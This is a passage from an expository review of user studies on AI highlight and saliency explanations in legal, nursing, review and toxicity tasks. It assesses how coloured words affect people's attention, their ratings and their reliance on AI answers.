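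D was 0.04 for all three complaints. The p-values, the probabilities of a gap at least that large if the highlights made no difference, were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Neither group's distribution correlated strongly with the importance scores, so students with highlights did not concentrate on the parts with the most blue highlighting.

Nielsen and colleagues ran the test on random draws from the two distributions, so the p-values depend on the number of draws rather than the number of students. They cannot show how much the result might change with a different set of students. The reported figures fit about 1,000 draws from each distribution. Two samples of that size from identical distributions would typically differ by about 0.04 by chance, so the true gap could be close to zero.

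The only sign of an effect was in the order in which students read. The researchers plotted each student's position in the document against the share of their time that had passed, so reading at a steady pace from beginning to end would produce a straight line. In the second complaint, students with highlights stayed closer to such a line than students without them (p < 0.0001), and the result did not depend on any one student.

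This p-value probably overstates the evidence. The test statistic is about 30 million, far too large for a comparison of 100 students, so the test must have treated individual moments of reading as separate observations. A student's position at one second largely determines their position at the next, so thousands of moments contain much less information than thousands of students would. The researchers also ran this test only on the second complaint, because the plots for the other two were clearly not straight. They concluded that a document's contents probably shape reading order more than highlights do, and that larger samples might settle the question.

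### What the scroll log could miss

The scroll log is the same whether a student reads every line or looks only at the words highlighted in blue. Nielsen and colleagues cite earlier research in which scroll position gave an unbiased estimate of attention. That research supports using the log to compare attention to different parts of a document, but not to different words on the same screen, where highlights could change one group's reading without changing its scrolling.

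The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has a similar weakness. If highlights doubled the time readers spent on one sentence per screen by taking time from neighbouring sentences, the running totals that the test compares would barely change, even with perfect gaze measurements.

The log also assigned some time to the wrong text. The questions appeared in a column beside the complaint, so when a student read a question or typed an answer, the log counted that time towards whichever lines of the complaint were visible. Students worked on their own computers, and any breaks they took would have been counted the same way. Since this happened in both groups, it would tend to make their distributions more alike.

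The choice of questions could also explain the null result. The highlights marked what the network had weighted in producing the summary, but the researchers wrote the questions independently of the highlights. One question asked in which state a debt collector had an address for service, a detail that does not belong in a summary of the allegations. A student looking for that address has good reason to ignore the blue words. If this explanation is right, the highlights had no effect on this task, rather than an effect missing from the log. They might still redirect the attention of a lawyer who is checking the summary itself.

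The lack of a time limit could also have prevented an effect, since readers without enough time for the whole complaint might read mainly the highlighted parts. The students did have some reason to work quickly, however, because they received the same $20 voucher however long they took.

Of these limits, only the scroll log and its analysis could have hidden a real shift. The mismatched questions and the lack of a deadline affect how far the result applies to other work.

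The evidence supports only the conclusion that highlights did not noticeably move students' time from one part of a complaint to another. Nielsen and colleagues also took this as a sign that AI assistance need not lead lawyers to abdicate their professional judgement. But the study cannot show whether highlights increase overreliance, because no student saw highlights that explained a bad summary. The researchers used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had both rated ready to publish, a standard met by 58 of the 100 complaints they chose from.

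### Faster work with the same highlights

The companion paper found that students who had highlights alone finished about 30 percent faster than students with no AI, and the quality of their work did not fall on any measure. The summary alone made no difference. The two together saved time, but less than highlights alone.

This is compatible with the null result on reading time, because the scroll analysis measures the share of time spent on each page. A student who spends 30 percent less time on every page has the same distribution as before. The students may have skimmed from one blue passage to the next on each screen, which the log could not detect. The two findings also come from different comparisons, since the analysis of where students read did not include the group with highlights alone.

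That group never saw the summary that the highlights were supposed to explain, so they could not have benefited from understanding the AI's answer better. The highlights may instead have helped them find the main allegations.

Norkute and colleagues had earlier tested the tool on the job Thomson Reuters built it for. Two experienced legal editors checked and corrected machine summaries of court cases. In the first round, each editor reviewed 11 cases with the attention-based highlights and 11 without. Three weeks later, in the second round, the researchers replaced the attention-based highlights with "source highlights", which mark the sentences whose wording overlaps most with the summary, regardless of what the network weighted.

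| Median time per case | Editor 1 | Editor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, no highlights | 131.7 s | 170.7 s |
| Round 1, attention-based highlights | 73.3 s | 83.5 s |
| Round 2, no highlights | 72.2 s | 128.0 s |
| Round 2, source highlights | 117.0 s | 129.5 s |

Across both editors, the median time fell from 148 to 83 seconds with the attention-based highlights, while source highlights saved no time. The editors did the first-round conditions in opposite orders, and both were much faster with highlights, so practice alone cannot explain the gain. But Editor 1 was as fast without highlights in the second round as with them in the first. With only two people and 11 cases per condition, differences between cases or sessions can evidently be as large as the reported effect.

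The coloured words may not account for all of the time saved either. The editors also had an index of pages, shaded by each page's average score, and could jump straight to the darkest one. The interface that Nielsen and colleagues describe has no such index. Norkute and colleagues also did not score the finished summaries, so the editors could have missed errors by working faster.

Both editors agreed that they trusted the summaries with attention-based highlights, and were neutral when the summaries had source highlights. They liked seeing pale blue throughout the text because it suggested that the system had examined the whole case. One described a case in which the blue passages didn't mention injuries, and was confident that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue".

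That confidence could be misplaced in a long case. At about 300 words per double-spaced page, the 4,800 words that the network processed fill 16 pages. The cases in the study averaged between 14 and 17 pages, so some probably continued past that point. An injury mentioned in the remaining pages would have no colour, however important it was.

On another occasion, a summary described an insurance case as a car accident, and an editor used the highlighted passages, which were mostly relevant, to find and correct the mistake. The highlights could help because an editor can check a summary against the allegations it describes.

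### Highlights on predicted outcomes

A predicted legal outcome is harder to check in this way. *Scalable and Explainable Legal Prediction* (Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2021) used a neural network to predict decisions and highlighted case text according to the network's attention weights. In a test with 61 people, the highlights "did not demonstrably improve human decision speed or accuracy". A small benefit is still possible, but the result is a reason not to generalise from two editors.

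Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, argues that an explanation needs to use concepts that have legal meaning or describe the facts of the case. For instance, in a dispute over an internet domain name, the complainant must show that the name is identical or confusingly similar to their trademark, that the other party has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the other party registered and used it in bad faith. A reader cannot tell from the highlighting which of these points a phrase supports, or whether it supports the complainant at all. Branting instead proposes a system that first identifies facts, such as that the domain name contains the whole trademark, and then predicts the decision from them.

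### Gaze and written reasons in nurse scheduling

Eye tracking can detect shifts in attention within a single screen, as it did for boxes on medical images. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used it to study how hospital staff respond to explanations of AI advice. Sixteen participants, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, wore eye-tracking glasses while they reviewed suggested changes to a shift plan. A rule-based program generated the suggestions to correct staffing problems and breaches of working-time rules. The experiment tested added explanations rather than coloured words. Each participant used one version that gave only the suggestions and another that added a short written reason to each, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

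When the advice came with reasons, the median share of gaze on it rose from 18.8 to 23.7 percent, and the share on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 percent. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without them, and their confidence hardly changed. The advice and the plan were parts of the same view, so a scroll log might not have recorded this change in gaze.

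Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reassured participants and partly replaced their own checking of the plan. The average times fit this account, since participants spent about 14 seconds longer on the advice and 20 seconds less on the plan, while their total viewing time stayed almost the same. However, these times varied widely between people, and the researchers found a reliable change only in the shares of viewing time. Some of the extra time on the advice was also probably because the reasons added text to read. Three participants did not notice the reasons.

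The acceptance figures do not show whether the reasons reduced checking, because Rollwagen and colleagues counted how many suggestions people accepted, not whether they accepted the right ones. A planner who checks less could still accept four or five suggestions out of six, including a bad one.

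## How readers judge importance from coloured words

The legal editor who thought any mention of injuries would have been highlighted in at least light blue inferred this from the depth of the colour. In 2022, Schuff and colleagues tested how people make such judgements. Participants' ratings of a word's importance depended mostly on its colour, but also on properties unrelated to the score, such as word length.

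### Rating words in red

Fifty crowdworkers each read the same 150 sentences from English online reviews, with the words and punctuation marks shaded in different depths of red. The researchers presented the shading as the work of an AI that classifies the sentiment of reviews. Participants rated how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The analysis used 7,442 of the 7,500 ratings, excluding those for very long words and those that took a minute or more.

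A random score between 0 and 1, rather than an AI model, set the saturation of the red on each word, and the scores were different for every participant. Random scores cover every depth of colour evenly and have no connection with the words. If readers rate long words higher than short words of the same colour, the difference must therefore come from the readers.

There is no correct rating for a shade, because nobody has defined whether a half-saturated red means 4 or 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore asked whether other properties changed the rating once they had accounted for colour. They used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, which assumes that each rating reflects a point on a continuous scale of perceived importance. In simplified form:

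*Perceived importance = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + the participant's own tendency*

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so the effect of word length, for example, can rise and then fall. The last term allows for people who give high ratings to everything and people whose ratings respond unusually strongly to colour. The full model also has terms for individual sentences and for combinations of properties. Six cut points, about 2 units apart, divide the continuous scale into the seven ratings, so a shift of 2 units changes a rating by roughly one point.

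### The size of the distortions

Colour's weakest and strongest effects on perceived importance differed by more than 10 units. Word length, sentence length, sentiment and repeated exposure each changed perceived importance by less than about 1 unit, or half a rating point.

Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may occur because longer words have a larger coloured area, but the fall is harder to explain. Words in long sentences received lower ratings than words of the same colour in short ones, possibly because a long sentence contains more shades, which makes readers less sure which red is the maximum. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants gave lower ratings at first to leave room on the scale for stronger colours later.

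Participants rated strongly positive or negative words as more important than neutral words of the same colour, which suggests that their ratings partly reflected what mattered to them. Some participants' comments support this explanation. One gave the full stop after "Room was amazing" a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color", because they could not see why a full stop would be important.

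A word's rating also depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence. One participant counted four levels of highlighting and gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest. Ranking colours is a sensible way to find the most important word in a sentence, but it misleads a reader who compares sentences, because the same score can look important in one and minor in another.

Participants also seemed to see very pale words as different in kind from words that looked uncoloured, even though their scores might be almost the same. One participant wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice" a surname.

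A single distortion is small compared with the effect of colour. If perceived importance rose evenly by 10 units across the colour range, a distortion of 0.8 units would have the same effect as changing a word's score by 0.08. But distortions can add up. A short, neutral word in a long sentence near the start of a session could be rated slightly lower for each of these four reasons, and four losses of 0.6 units would lower its rating by more than a point.

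### German sentences and real importance scores

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who rated how important randomly coloured words in German sentences were to an AI that supposedly checked facts. Word length, sentence length and repeated exposure affected the ratings again, but the rank of a word's colour did not. Capitalisation also affected the ratings. Words entirely in capitals scored 1.9 units above lower-case words, or about one rating point, but this estimate is rough because the standard error was almost 1 unit.

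A third experiment used importance scores from a neural network that classifies sentiment. The researchers computed the scores with integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each word as the input changes in small steps from a blank baseline to the real text. Sixty new participants each rated words in 50 sentences with the ordinary colours and 100 with two alternative displays. With the ordinary colours, the ratings were affected by word length, colour rank and how common a word is in the language. Sentence length, sentiment and repeated exposure had no significant effect.

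People may rely less on their own opinion when the colours make sense. Random scores often colour a full stop deep red, which gives participants a reason to doubt the display. But the effect of sentiment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06) in the third experiment, which collected only 3,000 ratings with the ordinary colours, fewer than half as many as the first. The smaller sample could explain the difference equally well. Apart from colour itself, only word length had a significant effect in all three experiments.

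### "New" and "York"

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of one word changes the rating of a neighbouring word. One example sentence describes a company with headquarters in New York "since its IPO". A participant who rates "York" also sees the colours of "New", which is part of the same phrase, and "since", which is not.

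In the first of two experiments, 64 crowdworkers rated the importance of one word in each of 150 Wikipedia sentences whose words were coloured at random. In the second, 36 crowdworkers rated words coloured according to SHAP scores for BART, a language model used as a fact-checker. Two neighbouring words counted as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often. "Ice hockey" meets both conditions, while "of the" is common but not a grammatical unit.

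The table shows how the neighbour's colour changed the rating of a word whose own colour stayed the same. "Towards" means that a darker neighbour raised the rating and a paler one lowered it. "Away" means the opposite.

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | Towards (p = 0.04) | No significant effect (p = 0.49) |
| Left, different phrase | Away (p = 0.002) | No significant effect (p = 0.37) |
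| Right, same phrase | No significant effect (p = 0.58) | Towards for pale words, away for medium ones (p = 0.01) |
| Right, different phrase | Away (p = 0.049) | No significant effect (p = 0.06) |

With random scores, a darker "New" made "York" seem more important, provided that "York" itself had a medium colour. A darker "since" made "York" seem less important. The colour of the second word in a phrase, such as "York" in "New York", had no measurable effect on how important participants rated the first.

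Jacovi and colleagues explain the opposite effects with a theory from psychology. People judge the parts of something as more alike when they attend to the whole, and notice contrasts when they attend to the details. A reader may see "New York" as one name and judge "York" to be closer in importance to "New", but see "York" and "since" as separate words and contrast them.

The estimated effects span about 1 unit for a left neighbour in the same phrase, 0.6 for a left neighbour outside the phrase and 0.3 for a right neighbour outside it. If the ratings were spaced on the scale as they were in the 2022 experiment, the largest effect is about half a rating point.

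The results with SHAP scores differed. The colour of "New" would no longer affect the importance rating of "York", but the colour of "York" would affect the rating of "New". Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. Random scores pair every shade with every other equally often, whereas SHAP scores make some pairs rare, so the estimates for those pairs are based on few ratings. The second experiment also had fewer participants.

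Even with random scores, the effect of "New" on "York" is fragile. In one of two alternative analyses that Jacovi and colleagues report in full, a change in how they identified phrases raised its p-value from 0.04 to 0.08. They describe their study as a "proof of existence", which is fair because it gives good reason to think that neighbouring colours can affect a reader, but no reliable way to predict the direction of the effect.

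Word length and repeated exposure also changed the ratings in both of these experiments, but sentence length did so in neither. Jacovi and colleagues question whether tools should keep colouring text word by word. Colouring "New York" as one block would at least stop readers from comparing its two halves, but the researchers did not test this.

### Corrected colours and bar charts

The two alternative displays in the third experiment of 2022 were attempts to prevent misreading. The first changed the colours to cancel the distortions that the statistical model predicted. For each word, the model estimates p, the importance that a reader will perceive in the actual sentence, and p_ref, the importance that the same score would convey in a neutral reference context. The predicted bias is

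*b = p − p_ref*

If b is positive, the word will look too important, so the program makes its colour paler. If b is negative, it makes the colour deeper. Each change also alters the colour ranks of the other words, so the program goes through the sentence many times, making smaller changes each time. In the review "many thanks 2scompany ...", it made "thanks" paler and every other word deeper.

The second display replaced the colours with a bar for each word. Every bar had the same amount of space, however long the word was, and the top and bottom of that space marked the highest and lowest possible scores. Schuff and colleagues expected this to remove the effect of word length and to stop readers from judging each word against the others.

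The table shows which properties had a significant effect on ratings with each display.

| Property | Ordinary colours | Corrected colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated exposure | No | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | No | Yes | No |
| Sentiment | No | Yes | No |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How common the word is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
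| Position in the sentence | No | No | Yes |

Bars removed the effect of word length. The fitted curve was practically flat, which supports the idea that people respond to the size of the coloured area. But readers still ranked the words in a sentence, even though the bars had a fixed top and bottom.

The case for corrected colours is weaker. Schuff and colleagues conclude that they removed the effect of repeated exposure, because the fitted curve sloped with ordinary colours and was flat with corrected ones. But the slope with ordinary colours was not significant in this experiment (p = 0.26), so there may have been no effect to remove. The correction also replaced one distortion from word length with another, and ratings now varied with sentence length, sentiment and capital letters.

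A likely reason is that the program calculated its corrections from the first experiment, in which other people rated randomly coloured words. If sentence length hardly affected the new participants, deepening the colours in long sentences would create a distortion instead of cancelling one. Any correction based on average readers has this weakness when the readers or scores change. Schuff and colleagues suggest that future versions could adapt to each person, particularly to correct distortions that come from personal opinion.

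The displays also changed how high the ratings were overall. Compared with ordinary colours, the corrected colours raised perceived importance by 1.1 units (about 0.7 of a rating point in this experiment), and the bars lowered it by 0.6 units (about 0.4 of a point). Neither level is more correct, but people who use two tools with different displays could form different impressions of the same scores.

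### Masks, contours and heat maps

For images, the closest equivalent is the 2023 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, although it measured how well people thought a map fitted an object instead of how important they thought each area was. The maps came from Grad-CAM and ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Ninety participants judged 60 maps each, and each person saw the maps in only one format, which was masks, contours or heat maps. A mask shows the areas that score above a cut-off, and a contour display draws lines through areas of equal score, as on a map of hills.

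For each photograph, the researchers outlined an object and showed nine versions of the same map with different settings, such as a higher or lower cut-off. Participants selected every version they thought faithfully captured the object, or none. The researchers then compared the number of selections with the actual overlap between map and object, calculated as the area the two share divided by the area covered by at least one of them.

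People selected more versions as the overlap grew, and the increase was steeper with the more detailed displays. For each rise of 0.1 in overlap, they selected about 0.85 more contour versions and 0.80 more heat maps, but only 0.44 more masks. The difference between contours and heat maps was not significant, and participants reported that contours took more mental effort.

The experiment does not show which display people read most accurately, because there was no correct number of versions to select. A steeper increase means that selections depended more on the overlap, but part of the difference comes from what the displays show. In one example, two participants saw different displays of the same polar bear and could both have read them correctly, yet they accepted different numbers of the nine versions. One saw a mask that split the bear into two separate pieces and accepted three. The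 other saw heat maps, accepted six, and seemed to overlook the darker band between the two bright areas.

Participants accepted an average of 3.6 versions when the map spilled over the edge of the object, compared with 2.4 when it covered only part of the object. They tolerated spillover more with contours and heat maps than with masks. This could matter when the model relies on the background. Zhao and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a photograph of a beagle on grass. The map fits the dog well enough that a viewer might assume the model's answer is "beagle" when it is "grass". The researchers deliberately chose maps that fit imperfectly, so the choice of display probably matters less when a map clearly hits or misses the object.

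### Faithful scores and mistaken impressions

Schuff and colleagues point out that people can misread a highlight even when its scores are entirely faithful. An erasure test involves no reader, so a tool can pass it and still leave people with a wrong idea of what the model used.

The errors are most likely to matter when two scores are close. Suppose again that perceived importance rises evenly by 10 units across the colour range. Words with scores of 0.50 and 0.45 would differ by half a unit, so a distortion of 0.8 units in favour of the second would make it seem more important. A word with a score of 0.90 would still seem more important than one with a score of 0.20.

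A more awkward problem is that readers' own opinions could lead them to dismiss highlights that should warn them about a model. A highlight is especially useful when it shows that a model depends on something absurd, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. But the participant who marked down the red full stop did so because a model seemed unlikely to use it. A reader who reasons this way may dismiss a highlight on "Posting" too.

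None of these experiments measured whether misreading changes decisions. Participants rated words or selected maps, and never had to accept or override a recommendation. In the 2022 English experiment, the researchers also underlined the word people were to rate, whereas someone using a real tool chooses which words to look at and may never consider the pale ones.

Researchers could test whether misreading the colours affects reliance by giving two groups the same recommendations and scores, showing the scores as ordinary colours to one group and as bars to the other, and comparing how many wrong recommendations each group accepts. Misreading might make little difference when one dark word determines the decision, but it could make more when the decision depends on weighing two words against each other, such as a complaint and a compliment in the same review.

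## Highlighted words in fake-review detection, text classification and exam questions

The participants who rated coloured words did not have to accept or reject an AI's answer. In most real tools, a highlight comes with an answer, so either could cause a change in people's decisions. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing people who see only the highlights, only the answer, both or neither. Experiments with text between 2018 and 2021 found that highlights alone did little to improve accuracy. When highlights accompanied an answer, they could lead people to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

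### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowdworkers had written the fakes for an earlier study. The AI was a linear classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It was right on 87 percent of the 320 reviews in the experiment. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews.

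The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in each review, either in a single colour or in shades of blue, with darker shades for larger weights. They did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "deceptive", because that would have revealed the AI's answer.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Review with highlights | Between 51.1% and 61.9% |
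| Review with the AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and shaded highlights | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without help, people did no better than guessing at telling fake reviews from genuine ones. Highlights alone produced a slight but statistically significant improvement, and shading the words by weight was not significantly better than using one colour. Lai and Tan suspect that the improvement depended on the practice reviews. One of these was a fake in which the word "my" was highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern in later reviews. Without that example, a reader who sees a highlighted "my" cannot know whether it suggests a fake or a genuine review.

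Later work found the same difficulty with words that affect a model's prediction in an unexpected direction. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), participants judged whether a sentiment classifier treated such words as evidence of positive or negative sentiment. Those given no further explanation were right 50 percent of the time, the same as guessing.

### Good and bad highlights

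Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, also withheld the answer but varied the quality of the highlights. Crowdworkers decided whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults, whether an abstract described technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. Most of the highlights came from earlier workers who had marked passages that justified their answers, so they show what a person found relevant, not what a model weighted. Two researchers rated how useful each passage would be to someone making the decision.

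The main experiment had 1,337 workers. One group saw no highlights. Four others saw highlights on every document, which were useful on all, two-thirds, one-third or none of the documents and uninformative or misleading on the rest. A sixth group saw the highlights of several earlier workers merged into one display.

Useful highlights on every document did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the questions. There was little room for improvement on the book question, where median accuracy without highlights was already 94 percent, but there was more room on the questions about abstracts, where it was only 67 percent for each.

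On the book question, bad highlights did reduce accuracy. Workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the reviews did significantly worse than every other group, including the group without highlights. Workers who never saw a useful highlight did not do significantly worse than the group without highlights. They may have learned to ignore the highlights, while workers who saw some useful ones may have had a reason to keep following them.

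Misleading highlights seem to have hurt performance much more than uninformative ones. For the question about social technology, Ramírez and colleagues calculated F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when people miss relevant papers or include irrelevant ones. The group without highlights scored 0.72. The group with useful highlights on a third of the abstracts scored 0.69 on abstracts with uninformative highlights and 0.18 on those with misleading ones. Each score came from different abstracts, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

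Good highlights mainly made workers faster. The median time for the book question fell from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds when every highlight was useful. In a second experiment, workers answered the question about social technology for long abstracts, 83 percent of which had useful highlights. Workers with highlights took 44 percent less time than those without when each page contained six abstracts, and 34 percent less when the job had more pages. Median accuracy was 67 percent in every group.

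Some of the 44 percent may be due to who chose to take part. Only 23 percent of workers assigned to the version without highlights did the job, compared with 41 percent of those assigned highlights. Ramírez and colleagues think the version without highlights kept the more committed workers, who may also have read more slowly.

Useless highlights could also make people faster. In the main experiment, the median time for the question about social technology was 32.5 seconds without highlights and 18.5 seconds when none of the highlights were useful. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers learned to dismiss the marked text and look elsewhere. But if workers had only ignored the colour, they should have taken about as long as the group without highlights. They may have skipped the marked passages, which left less to read, or taken less care. Faster work is therefore weak evidence that a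 highlight directed people to the right text.

A third experiment tested 1,035 workers using highlights chosen by two summarising models and a question-answering model. Between 18 and 62 percent of the highlights were useful, depending on the model and the question, and the workers' accuracy did not improve significantly. The question-answering model, a version of Google's BERT, searched for a supporting passage even when a paper had nothing to do with the question. Such a passage can make an irrelevant paper look relevant.

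### Adding highlights to the AI's answer

In the hotel experiment, highlights had a much larger effect once participants could also see the AI's answer. The answer alone raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, and shaded highlights raised it by another 10.6. Participants might have used the marked words to judge whether the answer made sense, or the words might have made them more willing to follow it. Overall accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations, because following an AI that is right 87 percent of the time is more accurate than guessing, whatever the reason for following it.

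The acceptance rates suggest that the main reason was participants' willingness to follow the AI. They accepted 78.7 percent of the answers that came with highlights, significantly more than when they saw the answer alone. Given their accuracy of 72.5 percent, this implies that they accepted about 79 percent of the correct answers and 74 percent of the wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between these two rates, so participants had little ability to tell when the AI was wrong.

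Lai and Tan also tested highlights on randomly chosen words. Participants accepted 73.4 percent of the answers shown with these highlights, again significantly more than when they saw the answer alone. Some of the increase in acceptance therefore did not depend on which words the model weighted. Acceptance was another 5.3 points higher with the real highlights, either because they contained useful information or because they looked more convincing.

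Stating the AI's accuracy had a similar effect. Participants accepted more answers when a message put the AI's accuracy at 50 percent than when they saw no message about accuracy, even though a coin toss would be just as accurate. The difference disappeared when the message added that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

### Reviews and exam questions with an equally accurate AI

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that earlier studies had usually tested an AI that was much more accurate than the participants. Explanations improved people's decisions in those studies, but the AI alone would have done better still. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate, so that people would gain little by simply following the AI. A person and the AI together could then be more accurate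 than either alone only if each corrected some of the other's mistakes. Researchers call this result complementary performance.

Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. The AI, a version of the language model RoBERTa, was right on 84 percent of each set of reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, unaided people scored 87 percent on the beer reviews, 85 percent on the book reviews and 67 percent on the LSAT questions.

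Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every question whether they were right. In the review tasks, they earned a bonus for exceeding 90 percent accuracy, which they could not reach by always following the AI.

One group worked alone, and every other group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. One of those groups saw only these. A second also saw highlights on the words that LIME scored as most important for the recommended answer. A third saw those highlights, plus highlights in another colour on the words that favoured the opposite answer.

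The adaptive condition switched between the two kinds of highlight depending on the AI's confidence. When confidence was above about 89 percent, the display marked only the words supporting the AI's answer. Below that threshold, it also marked words against it. The threshold divided each set of reviews in half, and seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half. In another version of this condition, one of the researchers, instead of LIME, chose the most convincing phrases.

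For the LSAT questions, participants read written reasons of up to two sentences instead of seeing highlighted words, because coloured words cannot easily show a logical contradiction. The LSAT results therefore don't measure the effect of importance highlights.

On the beer reviews, participants averaged 82 percent accuracy alone and 89 percent with the AI's recommendation and confidence, while the AI alone scored 84 percent. With highlights for the recommended answer added, participants averaged 88 percent, which was not significantly different from 89. The results were similar on the other tasks. All the assisted groups were more accurate than either unassisted participants or the AI alone, but no explanation, including the adaptive highlights and the researcher's phrases, significantly improved accuracy over showing just the recommendation and confidence.

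These averages combine opposite changes in accuracy. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining only the recommended answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because the beer task had two possible answers, this means participants accepted more of the AI's recommendations there, whether they were right or wrong.

Overreliance can rise considerably while average accuracy barely changes. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on eight, so if highlights raised acceptance of its correct recommendations by one percentage point, acceptance of its wrong ones would have to rise by more than five points to cancel the benefit. But the evidence for the size of the rise in overreliance is limited, because it comes from eight reviews and Bansal and colleagues report significance tests only for overall accuracy.

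The book reviews showed the opposite result. When the AI was wrong, highlights for its recommendation helped participants reject its mistakes, improving accuracy by 5 percent compared with showing its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easier to notice, because most people had judged the same reviews correctly without help. The immediate feedback could then have taught participants to distrust the AI. In a sample of written comments, 30 percent of participants in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23 percent in the beer task. Users of a real tool may never find out which of its answers were wrong, so they would have less opportunity to learn to distrust it.

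The adaptive highlights partly worked as intended. Participants agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure and they could see evidence for both answers. But to improve their accuracy, they had to reject the recommendations that were wrong and find the correct answer themselves. Of the 25 less confident recommendations in each set of reviews, 18 were correct, so distrusting them all equally would have led people to reject more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

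Participants liked the researcher's phrases better than LIME's. On the beer reviews, 53 percent rated the explanations useful with the researcher's phrases and 38 percent with LIME's, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Among those who said they used the highlights, about 30 percent used them to read faster and 17 percent used them to check the AI's reasoning.

### Toxic comments and a less accurate AI

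Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested an AI that was less accurate than the participants. In August 2018, 480 crowdworkers each read 48 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and estimated what proportion of people would consider each one toxic, choosing among four ranges from under 25 percent to over 75 percent. The researchers based the correct answer for each comment on the opinions of 54 other workers.

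The AI, a recurrent neural network, made the same estimate and highlighted in red the words it treated as toxic. Carton and colleagues deliberately included many comments it had misjudged. Its accuracy was 37.5 percent, and participants knew it was "not entirely reliable".

The table shows the four main conditions, each with 80 participants. Accuracy and the two kinds of error add up to 100 percent, apart from rounding.

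| | No help | Highlights only | Prediction only | Prediction and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.4% | 51.4% | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Toxicity underestimated | 27.6% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 33.7% |
| Toxicity overestimated | 17.9% | 13.3% | 16.0% | 13.9% |
| Agreement with the AI | 43.2% | 43.6% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Seconds per comment | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.9 | 10.0 |

Showing the AI's prediction raised participants' agreement with it by about 10 percentage points. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights did not significantly change accuracy or agreement, with or without the prediction, and did not help people detect the AI's mistakes. Carton and colleagues planned for enough participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy, so they could have missed a smaller one.

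Highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. Participants who saw only highlights underestimated toxicity more often and overestimated it less often than people without help, and both differences were significant. Adding highlights to the prediction shifted errors in the same direction, but the shifts were not significant. Carton and colleagues think people focused on the red words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere in the comment.

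The lack of highlights may also have misled participants into thinking a comment was harmless, much as a mammogram with no box may look clear. The network tended to leave comments unmarked when it judged them harmless. Participants with highlights were more likely to agree with predictions that a comment was not toxic and less likely to agree with predictions that it was, which could explain why overall agreement stayed the same. When the AI called a comment toxic, they could look at the red words and decide that these were not so bad, but when it called a comment harmless, they usually had no highlighted words to dispute.

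A simpler display, which marked toxic words from a fixed list regardless of context, produced similar results. This is only weak evidence that word lists work as well as neural networks for this purpose, because about half of the comments had little or no highlighting in either version.

The only clear benefit of the highlights was again speed. Showing participants the prediction added 1.7 seconds per comment, probably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion. Adding highlights removed this delay.

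Later work on toxic comments had more success with written explanations than Carton and colleagues had with highlights. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave participants explanations of the social bias that a comment implied. On difficult toxic examples, machine-written explanations improved performance by 2.4 percent and expert-written ones by 7.2 percent. Unlike a highlight, a written explanation can state why an apparently polite remark is offensive.

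### Why highlights can make wrong answers more convincing

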